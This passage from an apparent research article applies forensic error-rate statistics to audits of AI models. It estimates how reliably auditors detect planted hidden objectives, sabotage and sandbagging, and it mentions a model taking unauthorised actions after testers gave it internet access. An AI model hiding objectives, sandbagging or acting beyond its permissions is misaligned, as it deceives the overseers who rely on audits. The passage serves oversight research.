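The share of evaluation runs that ended in a break-in is not a miss rate either, because an audit judges a model, not a single run. The failures also came to light only because someone mistakenly connected the test to the internet. In a properly isolated exercise, the same recklessness would have harmed nobody and might have gone unnoticed. Other testers may find failures that a developer's search does not cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the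 AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

A single confirmed miss still disproves any claim that the audits always detect behaviour this serious. In a later system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents. These are the company's judgements about its own audits, though it has also given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate.

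Developers could learn more from future failures by keeping a register in which auditors listed, before each release, every problem they had found and how serious they thought it was. If ten serious problems came to light over the next two years and the auditors had correctly listed six, their hit rate would be 60% for the kind of problem that eventually surfaces. It could be much lower for problems that stay hidden.

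Models with known failures are also useful for testing auditors. A developer could give an older model such as Mythos 5 to auditors who have not read about the incidents and see whether they find its recklessness. Such auditors may be hard to find, since Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident.

### Reweighting a test to match real cases

A tester who knows that the test models differ from real cases can partly correct for it. The method is to divide the planted models into classes, measure the hit rate in each, and average those rates using the proportions expected in real work. With three classes,

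*H* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃

where *h* is the hit rate in a class, *w* is that class's share of real hidden objectives, and the three shares add up to 1.

In this invented example, half of the planted models are easy, but the tester believes that half of the real cases would be hard.

| When the behaviour appears | Planted models | Hits | Hit rate | Assumed share of real cases | Share × hit rate |
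|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary conversation | 20 | 19 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Only on certain topics | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Rarely, and the model denies it | 10 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **All** | **40** | **27** | **67.5%** | **100%** | **47%** |

The auditors found 67.5% of the planted models, but the reweighted estimate for real cases is 47%. If the tester instead assumed real shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the estimate would be 77%. Since nobody knows the true shares, the tester should publish the hit rate for each class and the results for several plausible mixtures, so that developers can substitute their own shares.

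The false alarm rate needs a separate calculation, based on how common each type of sound model is in practice. Suppose auditors wrongly flag one of 20 polished sound models and eight of 20 odd ones. The raw false alarm rate is 22.5%. If only 10% of real sound models are odd, the reweighted rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

The tester should define the classes before the audit, using features such as how often the behaviour appears and whether the model was trained not to confess. If the tester defined a "hard" class as whatever the auditors missed, its hit rate would be zero by definition. Reweighting also assumes that the planted models in a class are as difficult as the real cases in it, and that auditors behave the same way when the proportions change. Research on prevalence gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

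Reweighting the results cannot reveal the hit rate for a class that the test left out. Suppose 20% of real hidden objectives belong to such a class, and the other 80% have the mixture in the table. The tested classes then contribute 0.8 × 47%, or about 38 percentage points, to the overall hit rate, and the missing class could add between 0 and 20. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 58%, even if the hit rates for all the tested classes are known exactly.

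## How much a few test models can show

Reweighting treats the hit rate in each class as known, but a rate measured on two or ten models is uncertain. Treutlein and colleagues took one auditor's five correct verdicts to suggest that Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. An auditor who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But an auditor with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 40% would get a perfect score on that test about one time in eight (0.7³ × 0.6² = 12%). If 5% of real models had a hidden objective, only about 8% of that auditor's flags would be right.

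### The exact interval

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. The textbook method, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails for very small samples. If an auditor scores three hits in three tries, the standard error is zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Statisticians therefore often use the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, which they calculate directly from the binomial distribution.

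For *x* hits (or false alarms) in *n* models, the 95% interval runs from *L* to *U*:

- *L* is the true rate at which *x* or more would occur with a probability of 2.5%
- *U* is the true rate at which *x* or fewer would occur with a probability of 2.5%

Samuel Bowman, the auditor in the saboteur experiment, got three hits out of three. An auditor with a hit rate of *L* gets three in a row with probability *L*³, so setting *L*³ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of *L* = 29%. The upper limit is 100%, since a perfect auditor would also get three out of three. Bowman raised no false alarms on two clean models, so the upper limit *U* on his false-alarm rate satisfies (1 − *U*)² = 0.025, which gives *U* = 84%.

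| Experiment | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overt saboteurs, hits | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Overt saboteurs, false alarms | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Misaligned versions of Sonnet 4, hits | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Sandbagging, trial game, hits | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Sandbagging, trial game, false alarms | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Sandbagging, final game, first phase, false alarms | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
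| Anthropic's 2025 game, teams that found the objective | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

If many testers calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that the verdicts were independent and each had the same chance of being right. The method uses only the counts and ignores other evidence. Bowman had transcripts in which the saboteurs stated their goal, so his chance of catching another model that did the same is probably higher than the lower limit of 29%. He had no comparable proof that the clean models were clean, so the wide interval for false alarms is harder to dispute.

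A difference between two error rates can be real even when their intervals are wide. The British team raised three false alarms on six clean models across its trial game and the first phase of its final game, and all three came in the final game. If its chance of a false alarm had been the same in both, the three would all have fallen in the final game only one time in 20. That is moderate evidence that something changed between the games.

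Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) presents the four-team game as practice for auditors and a testbed for new techniques. The game is much less useful for estimating a hit rate. All four teams investigated the same model, so the interval of 19% to 99% only estimates how often teams like these would find that one objective. An estimate for hidden objectives in general would rest on a sample of one model. Even the estimate for this objective is doubtful, because the team that failed had less access than the others and so probably had a lower chance of success.

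### How many clean models a tester needs

An auditor with a false alarm rate of *f* gets through *n* clean models without a false alarm with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the tester needs enough models that an auditor with a rate of exactly 10% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

The tester therefore needs 29 clean models. For a limit of 5%, the same calculation with 0.95 in place of 0.9 gives 58.4, or 59 models. Both numbers are based on a one-sided limit, because a tester who wants to rule out a high false alarm rate doesn't need a lower limit. The two-sided interval in the table above would require 36 models for the 10% limit and 72 for the 5% limit.

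An auditor who makes a mistake can still meet the standard, but only over a longer test.

| False alarms | Models needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a row before the audits begin. Suppose the tester plans to use 29 models and, after a single false alarm, extends the test to 46. An auditor with a true rate of 10% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7%.

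Many good auditors would also fail the shortest test. An auditor with a true false alarm rate of 5%, half the limit, would get through 29 clean models without a mistake only 23% of the time. The 61-model test, which allows two mistakes, raises this to 41%. For an auditor with a true rate of 1%, the chance of passing rises from 75% to 98%.

Auditing 29 clean models would take about 12 hours at Bowman's pace of five models in two hours. The British team spent 32 person-hours per model in the first phase of its final game, a pace at which the same test would take 928 person-hours. The tester would also have to mix in planted models, or the auditors would soon learn to clear every model.

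The last column is the relevant one for a developer who wants to act on a flag without much further checking. In the earlier example, where 5% of models were affected, reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raised the share of correct flags from 32% to 83%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 clean models, and the saboteur experiment and the final sandbagging game had only five between them.

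### When verdicts are not independent

A tester might try to reach 59 verdicts by having ten teams examine the same six clean models. That gives 60 verdicts, but a model that confuses one team will often confuse others, so the tenth verdict on a model adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of verdicts on each model, and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same model. The correlation is 0 if two verdicts on the same model agree no more often than verdicts on different models, and 1 if all verdicts on a model are the same. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

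With ten teams and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 60 verdicts give only as much information as about 16 independent ones. If nobody raised a false alarm, the tester could claim a false alarm rate below about 17%, compared with 5% if all 60 verdicts were independent. With a correlation of 1, the 60 verdicts would be equivalent to six, and the tester could only claim a rate below 39%. A tester who sees no false alarms can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every verdict is the same, so the estimate has to come from other tests or from an assumption.

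The formula also applies to verdicts by the same team, with *m* as the number of models each team examines. If one team examines 60 clean models, the tester learns a good deal about that team but little about the profession. However many models the team examines, the tester learns no more about the profession's rate than from 1/*ρ* independent verdicts, which is ten verdicts when the correlation is 0.1.

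### The 896 runs in AuditBench

With the best tool set, AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded in 58.0% of 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to 61%.

The runs are far from independent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, with ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes for each behaviour would be about 23 of 64, and 60 would be almost ten standard deviations above that.

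| Assumption | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the best tool set |
|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 896 | 55% to 61% |
| Runs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5 | 105 | 49% to 67% |
| All runs on the same model have the same result | 56 | 45% to 71% |
| All runs on the same behaviour have the same result | 14 | 29% to 82% |

The first three intervals use the textbook approximation, which is adequate for samples of this size. The last is the exact interval for eight successes in 14 (57%). It is an extreme case because it assumes that every run on a behaviour had the same result, which would make 17 successes in 64 runs impossible. The true uncertainty is somewhere between that shown in the first row and that in the last.

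Adding new behaviours would help much more than adding runs. If runs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many runs would raise the effective sample size only from 105 to 111.

The choice of behaviours also affects comparisons between tools. With access to summaries from the automated auditor Petri, the agent's overall success rate was 30.9%, which is 4.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary chat. The agent found deference to users in 24 more runs with the summaries than with ordinary chat, but found the concern for animal welfare in 23 fewer. The gap between the two tool sets would shrink to about 2 points without the animal welfare models and grow to about 8 without the deference models. The best tool set beats ordinary chat by 22.5 points, so that comparison depends less on any one behaviour.

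The wide intervals matter only for generalising beyond these 56 models. The 896 runs measure the agent's average success on the models themselves quite precisely. They are much weaker evidence about behaviours that the researchers did not plant, and no interval can correct for the researchers choosing the 14 behaviours instead of drawing them at random. The models were also all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues have released versions built on Qwen 3 14B, which other researchers could use to check whether the results carry over.

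### Letting examiners differ

The larger Ames study of firearms examiners had the same problem on a bigger scale. Its 2,835 usable answers on non-matching cartridge cases came from 173 examiners, about 16 from each. Chumbley and colleagues rejected the exact interval because it gives every examiner the same chance of error. They used a beta-binomial model instead, which works in two steps:

1. Each examiner has a personal error probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*.
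2. The number of errors an examiner makes follows a binomial distribution with that personal probability.

The researchers choose the *α* and *β* that make the observed errors most likely, and the average error probability is then *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). If this average is *π*, the variance of the number of errors in *n* comparisons by one examiner is

*nπ*(1 − *π*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* = 1 ÷ (*α* + *β* + 1)

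The part in square brackets is the design effect again, with the examiner in place of the model. When all examiners are alike, *ρ* is close to 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary binomial variance.

| | False matches | Exact interval | Beta-binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bullets** | 20 of 2,842 | 0.43% to 1.08% | 0.305% to 1.42% |
| **Cartridge cases** | 26 of 2,835 | 0.60% to 1.34% | 0.548% to 1.57% |

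Allowing error rates to differ between examiners widens the interval by about 70% for bullets and 40% for cartridge cases. For cartridge cases, Monson and colleagues report that 12 examiners made one false match, four made two and two made three. If the errors had fallen at random, only about two examiners would have made more than one, but six did. Errors were more concentrated for bullets, where two examiners made four each.

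That pattern supports the model better than the researchers' formal test does. They found strong evidence that examiners differ in how often they correctly eliminate a gun, but their test combined false matches with inconclusive answers because false matches were so rare. Examiners could therefore differ on the test merely because some are more cautious. Chumbley and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal evidence for the beta distribution. They chose it because it can take many shapes, and it is certainly more realistic than a single error rate for everyone.

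The 2011 fingerprint study used a simple method to calculate its intervals. Hendricks and Neumann reanalysed its data in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019). They simulated the study a million times, letting error rates vary between examiners, and gave most weight to the simulations that resembled the real results. Their interval for false identifications was 0% to 0.48% of all non-matching pairs presented, compared with 0.04% to 0.24% from the simple method.

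Some of that extra width probably comes from their method. They give a range of 0% to 6.03% for wrong exclusions on the better prints, but examiners made 450 such errors, so a true rate near zero is hardly possible. They are right that ignoring differences between examiners makes an interval too narrow, but their figures don't reliably show by how much. Their model also doesn't account for many examiners judging the same pairs.

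### The 37-gun argument

The beta-binomial interval also ignores differences between guns. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that the model of gun appears to affect error rates and that their calculation leaves this out, though they think differences between examiners are probably a larger source of dependence.

Cuellar and colleagues argue that examiners' accuracy depends heavily on the guns tested. They cite a study by Mattijssen and colleagues in which 77 examiners judged the same 38 matching pairs of cartridge cases, each pair from a different Glock pistol. The share of definite answers that were correct ranged from 45% on the hardest pair to 100% on the easiest. On 22 non-matching pairs, it ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers chose difficult items on purpose and showed examiners only images of one kind of mark, but the differences between pairs are still large.

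The Ames cartridge cases came from only 37 guns. According to Cuellar and colleagues, a valid 95% interval for the false positive rate would therefore include values above 18%, while the published interval stops at 1.57%. Their calculation sets aside the study's other faults and makes these assumptions:

- The guns and the examiners are independent random draws from their populations.
- For a given pair of guns, one examiner's false match does not make another examiner's more likely.
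- For a given examiner, a false match on one pair of guns does not make one on another pair more likely.

They assume nothing about how much guns can differ. Their interval extends the exact one by keeping any candidate rate for which they can describe at least one population of guns and examiners that fits the results. A population fits if it has at least a 2.5% chance of producing 26 or fewer false matches and at least a 2.5% chance of producing 26 or more. To show that 18% belongs in the interval, they need only one fitting population with that rate, which they construct as follows.

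1. Suppose 9.42% of guns are troublesome. Whenever an examiner compares a cartridge case from a troublesome gun with one from a different gun, the result is a false match. When both guns are ordinary, the chance of a false match is 0.6%, the lower end of the exact interval.
2. A non-matching comparison involves two guns, so the chance that at least one is troublesome is 1 − 0.9058², or 17.95%. Comparisons between two ordinary guns add 0.82 × 0.6%, or 0.49%. The average false positive rate is therefore about 18.4%.
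3. The chance that a sample of 37 guns contains no troublesome ones is 0.9058³⁷, or 2.57%. In that case, examiners would make 26 or fewer false matches with a probability of at least 97.5%. Multiplying the two gives 2.51%, just over the required 2.5%.
4. The other 97.4% of samples contain at least one troublesome gun. Every gun appeared in enough non-matching comparisons for a troublesome one to produce 26 or more false matches by itself.

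Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the interval includes 18.4%. Its upper limit could be higher, since another imaginary population with a higher rate might also fit the results.

The 9.42% comes from much the same arithmetic as the clean-model table. If none of 37 randomly chosen guns is troublesome, the share of troublesome guns in the population could still be more than 9%, and the effect roughly doubles because each comparison involves two guns. Adding another thousand examiners would barely change the result, whereas using about 160 guns would bring the rate in this example down to 5%.

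Firearms researchers do not appear to have published a reply to this calculation. The dispute that Undark described in March 2026 was mostly about inconclusive answers and whether examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. The calculation is open to reasonable objections, though, because its imaginary gun fools every examiner, whichever gun of the same model they compare it with. It is more plausible that two guns made one after the other in a factory would leave similar marks, which would cause errors only when examiners compared those two. If a troublesome gun misled examiners half the time, the rate in the example would be about 9.5% instead of 18.4%.

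These guns were also not sampled at random, so neither the wide interval nor the narrow one applies to guns used in crimes.

Quoting 18% as an estimate would be a mistake. Hendricks and Neumann object to saying that an error rate "could be as high as" some upper limit, because the limit alone doesn't show how likely such a rate is. Cuellar told Undark that the published rates might be a few points off or completely misleading, and that nobody knows which. Her co-author Michael Rosenblum has testified on this subject as an expert for the defence, and the FBI paid for the Ames study, so both sides have interests to declare.

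The calculation still shows that the upper limit of 1.57% applies only if guns barely differ, and the study's own data show that they differ considerably. A more realistic analysis would estimate the variation between guns and between examiners together, and probably give an upper limit between 1.57% and 18%.

### Thirty teams and five clean models

Clean models correspond to the guns in this argument. Suppose 30 teams each examine the same five clean models and nobody raises a false alarm. If the 150 verdicts were independent, the tester could claim a false alarm rate below 2%. But if some clean models fool every team, the test shows only that these five do not. By the same one-sided calculation, up to 45% of clean models could still fool every team (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The doubling from the gun example does not apply here because an auditor judges one model at a time.

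It also seems more likely that one model would mislead every auditor than that one gun would mislead every firearms examiner. In the sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly suspected the model Baobab largely because of quirks that any other team would also have noticed. Only one team examined it, so nobody knows how many others would have made the same mistake.

The tester could instead give each team its own five clean models, 150 in all. If verdicts by the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, and the 150 verdicts provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. If no team raised a false alarm, the results would show a false-alarm rate below about 3%, even if some clean models would cause every team to raise one. Training 150 clean models costs more than training five, but the teams do no more work. However, a team with several false alarms might simply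 have received the hardest models.

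## Measuring differences between audit teams

When one team flags a model and another clears it, the disagreement has four possible explanations. One team may be better at telling planted models from clean ones. The teams may be equally good at that, but one may be more willing to flag a model on the same evidence. One may have had better tools or more access, for example to the model's training data. Or the disagreement may be due to chance, and either team could have reached a different verdict if it had repeated the audit.

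A developer would respond differently to each cause of disagreement between teams. It can replace a team that lacks skill, ask for stronger evidence from a team that reports problems too readily, or give a team the access it was missing. If the disagreement is due to chance, changing teams won't help, but commissioning several audits of each model might.

### Separating skill from willingness to flag

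Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a team's skill from its willingness to flag models. It assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion in the auditor, who flags every model for which that amount is above some threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for clean models and another, with the same width but a higher average, for planted models.

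Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. Then:

- sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)
- threshold, *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is zero when it lies midway between the centres and negative when the auditor flags readily. The three teams below are invented.

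| Team | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *z* (hits) | *z* (false alarms) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| C | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Teams A and B are equally good at telling planted models from clean ones, and A would get B's results if it required more evidence before flagging a model. Only team C is better at this. The choice between A and B still matters to a developer. If 5% of models have a hidden objective, 11% of the models A flags have one, compared with 24% of the models B flags, but B misses four times as many hidden objectives as A.

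Small tests give very rough estimates of sensitivity. If Team A's rates came from ten planted and ten clean models, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 0.2 to 2.9. A perfect score is even less informative because the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. The usual fix adds half a flag and half a clearance to the results for each kind of model. With this fix, the perfect score on three planted and two clean models in the saboteur experiment gives a sensitivity of 2.1. A perfect score on 30 planted and 20 clean models would give 4.1, so the 2.1 mostly reflects the size of the test.

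The two curves may also have different widths. Some planted models are easy to spot and others are hard, so auditors' suspicion probably varies more for planted models than for clean ones. A tester can check this if auditors state their confidence, because each confidence level can serve as a separate threshold. Scurich and Albright recommend that firearms examiners give a confidence rating with every judgement, partly to avoid arguments about what an inconclusive answer means. Audit teams that report probabilities already provide such a rating.

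A team's sensitivity depends on both its skill and its tools, so a mediocre team that can read a model's private reasoning may well score higher than an excellent one that can only chat with the model.

### How often examiners repeat their own answers

To find out how much disagreement is due to chance, a tester can compare repeatability with reproducibility. Repeatability is how often the same examiner gives the same answer when shown an item again, and reproducibility is how often different examiners give the same answer to the same item. If examiners contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other, they probably don't differ much in skill or standards.

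Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners from the 2011 fingerprint study. About seven months after the first test, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs again, without being told they were repeats. The examiners repeated 89% of their correct identifications and 91% of their correct exclusions. Most changes were to or from an answer that reached no conclusion, but nine of the 265 correct identifications became wrong exclusions.

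The changes were concentrated on certain pairs. Examiners had originally been unanimous about whether to declare an identification on 257 of the 389 matching pairs. On the retest, at least one examiner changed their decision on only two of those pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. Examiners also repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult.

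On non-matching pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the disagreement between examiners therefore came from borderline prints that the same person might judge differently on another day.

Errors were less repeatable than correct answers. In the retests, examiners repeated none of the four false identifications and 68 of the 226 wrong exclusions (30%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19% of the wrong exclusions. They explain that some examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate. An audit team that checks its own work months later may also catch many of its mistakes, but another team would probably catch more.

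### The Ames repeat rounds

Firearms examiners were less consistent. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) reports these rates of agreement from the later rounds of the larger Ames study, averaged over bullets and cartridge cases.

| | Matching sets | Non-matching sets |
|---|---|---|
| **Same examiner, second time** | 78.3% | 64.5% |
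| **Different examiners** | 67.3% | 36.5% |

These figures count a switch between any two of the three kinds of inconclusive as a disagreement. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) also gives results with the three kinds combined. On non-matching bullets, examiners in the combined results disagreed with themselves 16% of the time and with each other 45% of the time. The gap between these rates is much wider than for fingerprints, so most of the disagreement about these bullets reflects lasting differences between examiners. Some of those differences are in threshold, since certain laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone.

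The Ames researchers concluded that examiners were consistent because they agreed more often than chance would predict. They calculated chance agreement by multiplying each answer's share in one round by its share in the other and adding up the products. Suppose a light flashes blue 10% of the time, red 50% and green 40%. A person who cannot see the colours but guesses twice in those proportions will give the same answer both times 42% of the time (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4²).

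Dorfman and Valliant, who use this example, object that doing better than a blind guesser is a very low standard. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance an examiner achieves:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A person who sees the light clearly 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time will give the same answer twice about 88% of the time. Their kappa is 0.79, close to the share of flashes they saw. On non-matching bullets, the average observed agreement was 63.4% and the average expected agreement was 55.8%, so kappa was about 0.17. For matching bullets, it was about 0.39. Dorfman and Valliant suggest a minimum of 0.8 for evidence that can send people to prison, and very few examiners reached it.

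Kappa is too harsh here, though, because the researchers calculated agreement separately for matching and non-matching sets. Suppose an examiner correctly eliminates 95% of non-matching sets in each round and calls a random 5% inconclusive. Observed and expected agreement are both 90.5%, so kappa is zero, even though the examiner is nearly always right. Dorfman and Valliant are right that better-than-chance agreement proves little, but the raw rates of disagreement support their case better than the 0.8 standard does.

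Examiners rarely reversed their conclusions outright, switching between identification and elimination on 16 of 960 matching bullet sets and seven of 1,855 non-matching ones. They had falsely identified 19 of those non-matching sets the first time and repeated only two of the errors. This supports the claim by Monson and colleagues that identifications are unlikely when the items do not match. The examiners were fairly consistent about which sets looked alike, but not about when they had enough evidence for a definite conclusion.

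Dorfman and Valliant could not calculate kappa for individual examiners because the Ames researchers had not released the data. *A call for open science in forensics* describes the opposition to releasing such data as an "egregious failure". Testers of audit teams can avoid this complaint by publishing every team's answer on every model, using codes instead of team names if necessary.

### Repeated runs of an investigator agent

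Measuring a human team's repeatability requires a long delay or a disguised copy of the model. Measuring an investigator agent's repeatability requires neither, and AuditBench's 16 runs on each model already provide the data.

One measure of repeatability is the share of all pairs of runs that have the same outcome. In AuditBench, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs when it had a sparse autoencoder, so 47% of pairs agree. It succeeded once with ordinary chat and 15 times with some other tools, and in both cases 87.5% of pairs agree. Because this measure doesn't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success, repeatability should be reported with the hit rate.

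Runs count as repeats only if the agent has the same underlying model, tools, instructions and budget each time. Comparing different agents, or the same agent set up by different laboratories, measures reproducibility. Agents built on the same model may miss the same behaviours, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between agents built on different models. Running one agent many times averages out chance variation in its results, but it won't reveal a behaviour that the agent never looks for.

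### Comparing teams on the same models

Radiology researchers use a multi-reader multi-case design to compare doctors. Several doctors each read several scans, and the analysis allows for variation among both doctors and scans. In the simplest version, every doctor reads every scan. If every audit team likewise examines every test model, a tester can see which teams flag more models than others and which models most teams get wrong. The tester can also look for teams that are good at finding one kind of problem but poor at finding another, such as sabotage in code and political bias. Telling such a pattern from chance requires repeated audits or several models of each kind.

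When teams audit different sets of models, a logistic model can correct for some sets being harder, provided that the sets partly overlap. It gives each team and each test model a number and predicts:

P(team flags a planted model) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(team term + model term))

A team with a higher team term finds more, and a model with a higher model term is easier to catch. In this invented example, Team E has a term of 1 and Team F has a term of 0. Easy models have a term of 2 and hard models have a term of −1.

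| Team | Hit rate on easy models | Hit rate on hard models | Models assigned | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 95% | 50% | 2 easy, 8 hard | 59% |
| F | 88% | 27% | 8 easy, 2 hard | 76% |

Team E is better on both kinds of model but has a much lower overall hit rate because it received more of the hard ones. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2020) uses statistical models of this kind to compare fingerprint examiners who judged different prints.

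The correction depends on teams auditing some of the same models. If E and F have no models in common and no other team links them, adding 1 to E's term and subtracting 1 from the term of every model it audited leaves all the predictions unchanged. The tester then cannot tell from the data whether E is a strong team with hard models or a weak team with easy ones, unless the models were assigned at random. Teams do not need to audit all the same models, however. In the 2011 fingerprint study, each examiner judged only about 100 of the 744 pairs.

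The tester should also estimate separate team terms for planted and clean models. A team that flags readily will have high terms for both, while a skilled team will have a high term for planted models and a low one for clean models.

### What the examiners' share of the variation means

Luby and Kadane used a logistic model of this form to study inconclusive answers. It has one term for how readily an examiner reaches a conclusion and another for how easy it is to reach one on a given item. The examiners' share of the variation is the variance of the examiner terms divided by the total variance of both.

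| Items | Variance between examiners | Variance between items | Examiners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints | 1.9 | 26.8 | 7% |
| Non-matching fingerprints | 4.1 | 16.3 | 20% |
| Matching bullets | 1.3 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Non-matching bullets | 9.1 | 1.4 | 87% |

The bullet figures are for examiners who made at least one elimination based on fine marks. For examiners who made none, the shares are 55% on matching bullets and 99.5% on non-matching ones.

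On matching items, fingerprint examiners varied slightly more than firearms examiners (1.9 against 1.3). The fingerprint examiners accounted for only 7% of the variation because the researchers used a much wider range of items, from prints that nobody could use to prints that everybody could. If the fingerprints had varied only as much as the bullets, the same examiners would have accounted for about 45%. On non-matching items, the firearms examiners differed more.

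A share of 7% can also hide large differences between examiners. A variance of 1.9 is a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the model's scale. If an average examiner has a 50% chance of reaching a conclusion on a print, an examiner one standard deviation more cautious has a 20% chance, and one who is one standard deviation less cautious has an 80% chance.

The 99.5% figure should not be taken literally, because the model has difficulty estimating how much people vary when they nearly all give the same answer. Those examiners answered inconclusive on almost every non-matching bullet, so they hardly differed in practice, and a simpler calculation from their observed answers gives a share of 25%.

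The ratio also leaves out the randomness of individual answers, which statisticians usually give a variance of about 3.3 (π² ÷ 3) on this scale. Including it would reduce the examiners' share for matching bullets from 37% to 19%.

None of these percentages is an error rate. If audit teams accounted for almost none of the variation in inconclusive verdicts, they would be hesitating over the same models, but they could still all be wrong about the others. A tester should publish the two variances as well as the ratio, so that readers can tell whether a low percentage comes from similar teams or from a varied set of models.

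### Why four teams were not enough

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game cannot show how much audit teams differ. One of the four teams failed, but it also had less access than the others, so the failure could be due to the team, its access or both.

Even with equal access, one attempt per team would not have been enough to distinguish identical teams from very different ones. If each of the four teams had a 75% chance of finding this objective, exactly three would find it 42% of the time. The result would be the same if three teams always found it and the fourth never did.

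To separate these explanations, a tester has to vary access independently of the team. Each team could audit some models with the training data and others without it, and the tester could rotate the assignments so that every model is audited under both conditions. With several planted models of each kind, the tester could then see whether a team consistently does worse than others with the same access.

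### Estimating a rate for a team with few cases

A team that raises one false alarm on three clean models has an observed false alarm rate of 33%, but three models are too few to estimate its true rate reliably. Partial pooling combines the team's own results with those of other teams, and gives the team's own results more weight as it audits more models.

The beta-binomial model provides a simple version. Suppose earlier tests of many teams suggest that their false alarm rates follow a beta distribution with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, which has an average of 10%. After *x* false alarms on *n* clean models, the estimate for a team is

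(*α* + *x*) ÷ (*α* + *β* + *n*)

This is the same as adding ten imaginary clean models with one false alarm to the team's record.

| Team's record | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 7.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 of 30 | 33% | 28% |

A team is no longer rated as perfect for making no errors on three models, or as poor for making a single mistake. After 30 models, the team's own results count for three-quarters of the estimate.

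Hendricks and Neumann apply the same principle to fingerprint examiners with a more complicated method. They estimate each examiner's risk of error, even for examiners with no recorded errors, from every kind of answer the examiner gave and from the results of the whole group. They suggest laboratories could use the estimates to offer extra training before an examiner makes a mistake.

Partial pooling works well on average but can make a very bad team look much better than it is. If a team's true false alarm rate is 60%, a record of about two in three is expected, and the estimate of 23% is far too low. The method also needs results from enough teams to estimate how much they vary, and nobody has such results for alignment auditors. With only four or five teams, the tester's assumptions about *α* and *β* would largely determine the estimates. The raw counts should therefore appear beside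 any pooled estimate.

A profession's average can also be a bad starting point when cases differ a great deal. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) found that results varied so much between participants, gun models and types of ammunition that they advise against summarising the study with overall rates. Audit teams would need separate averages for clearly different kinds of model.

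### When two organisations assess the same model

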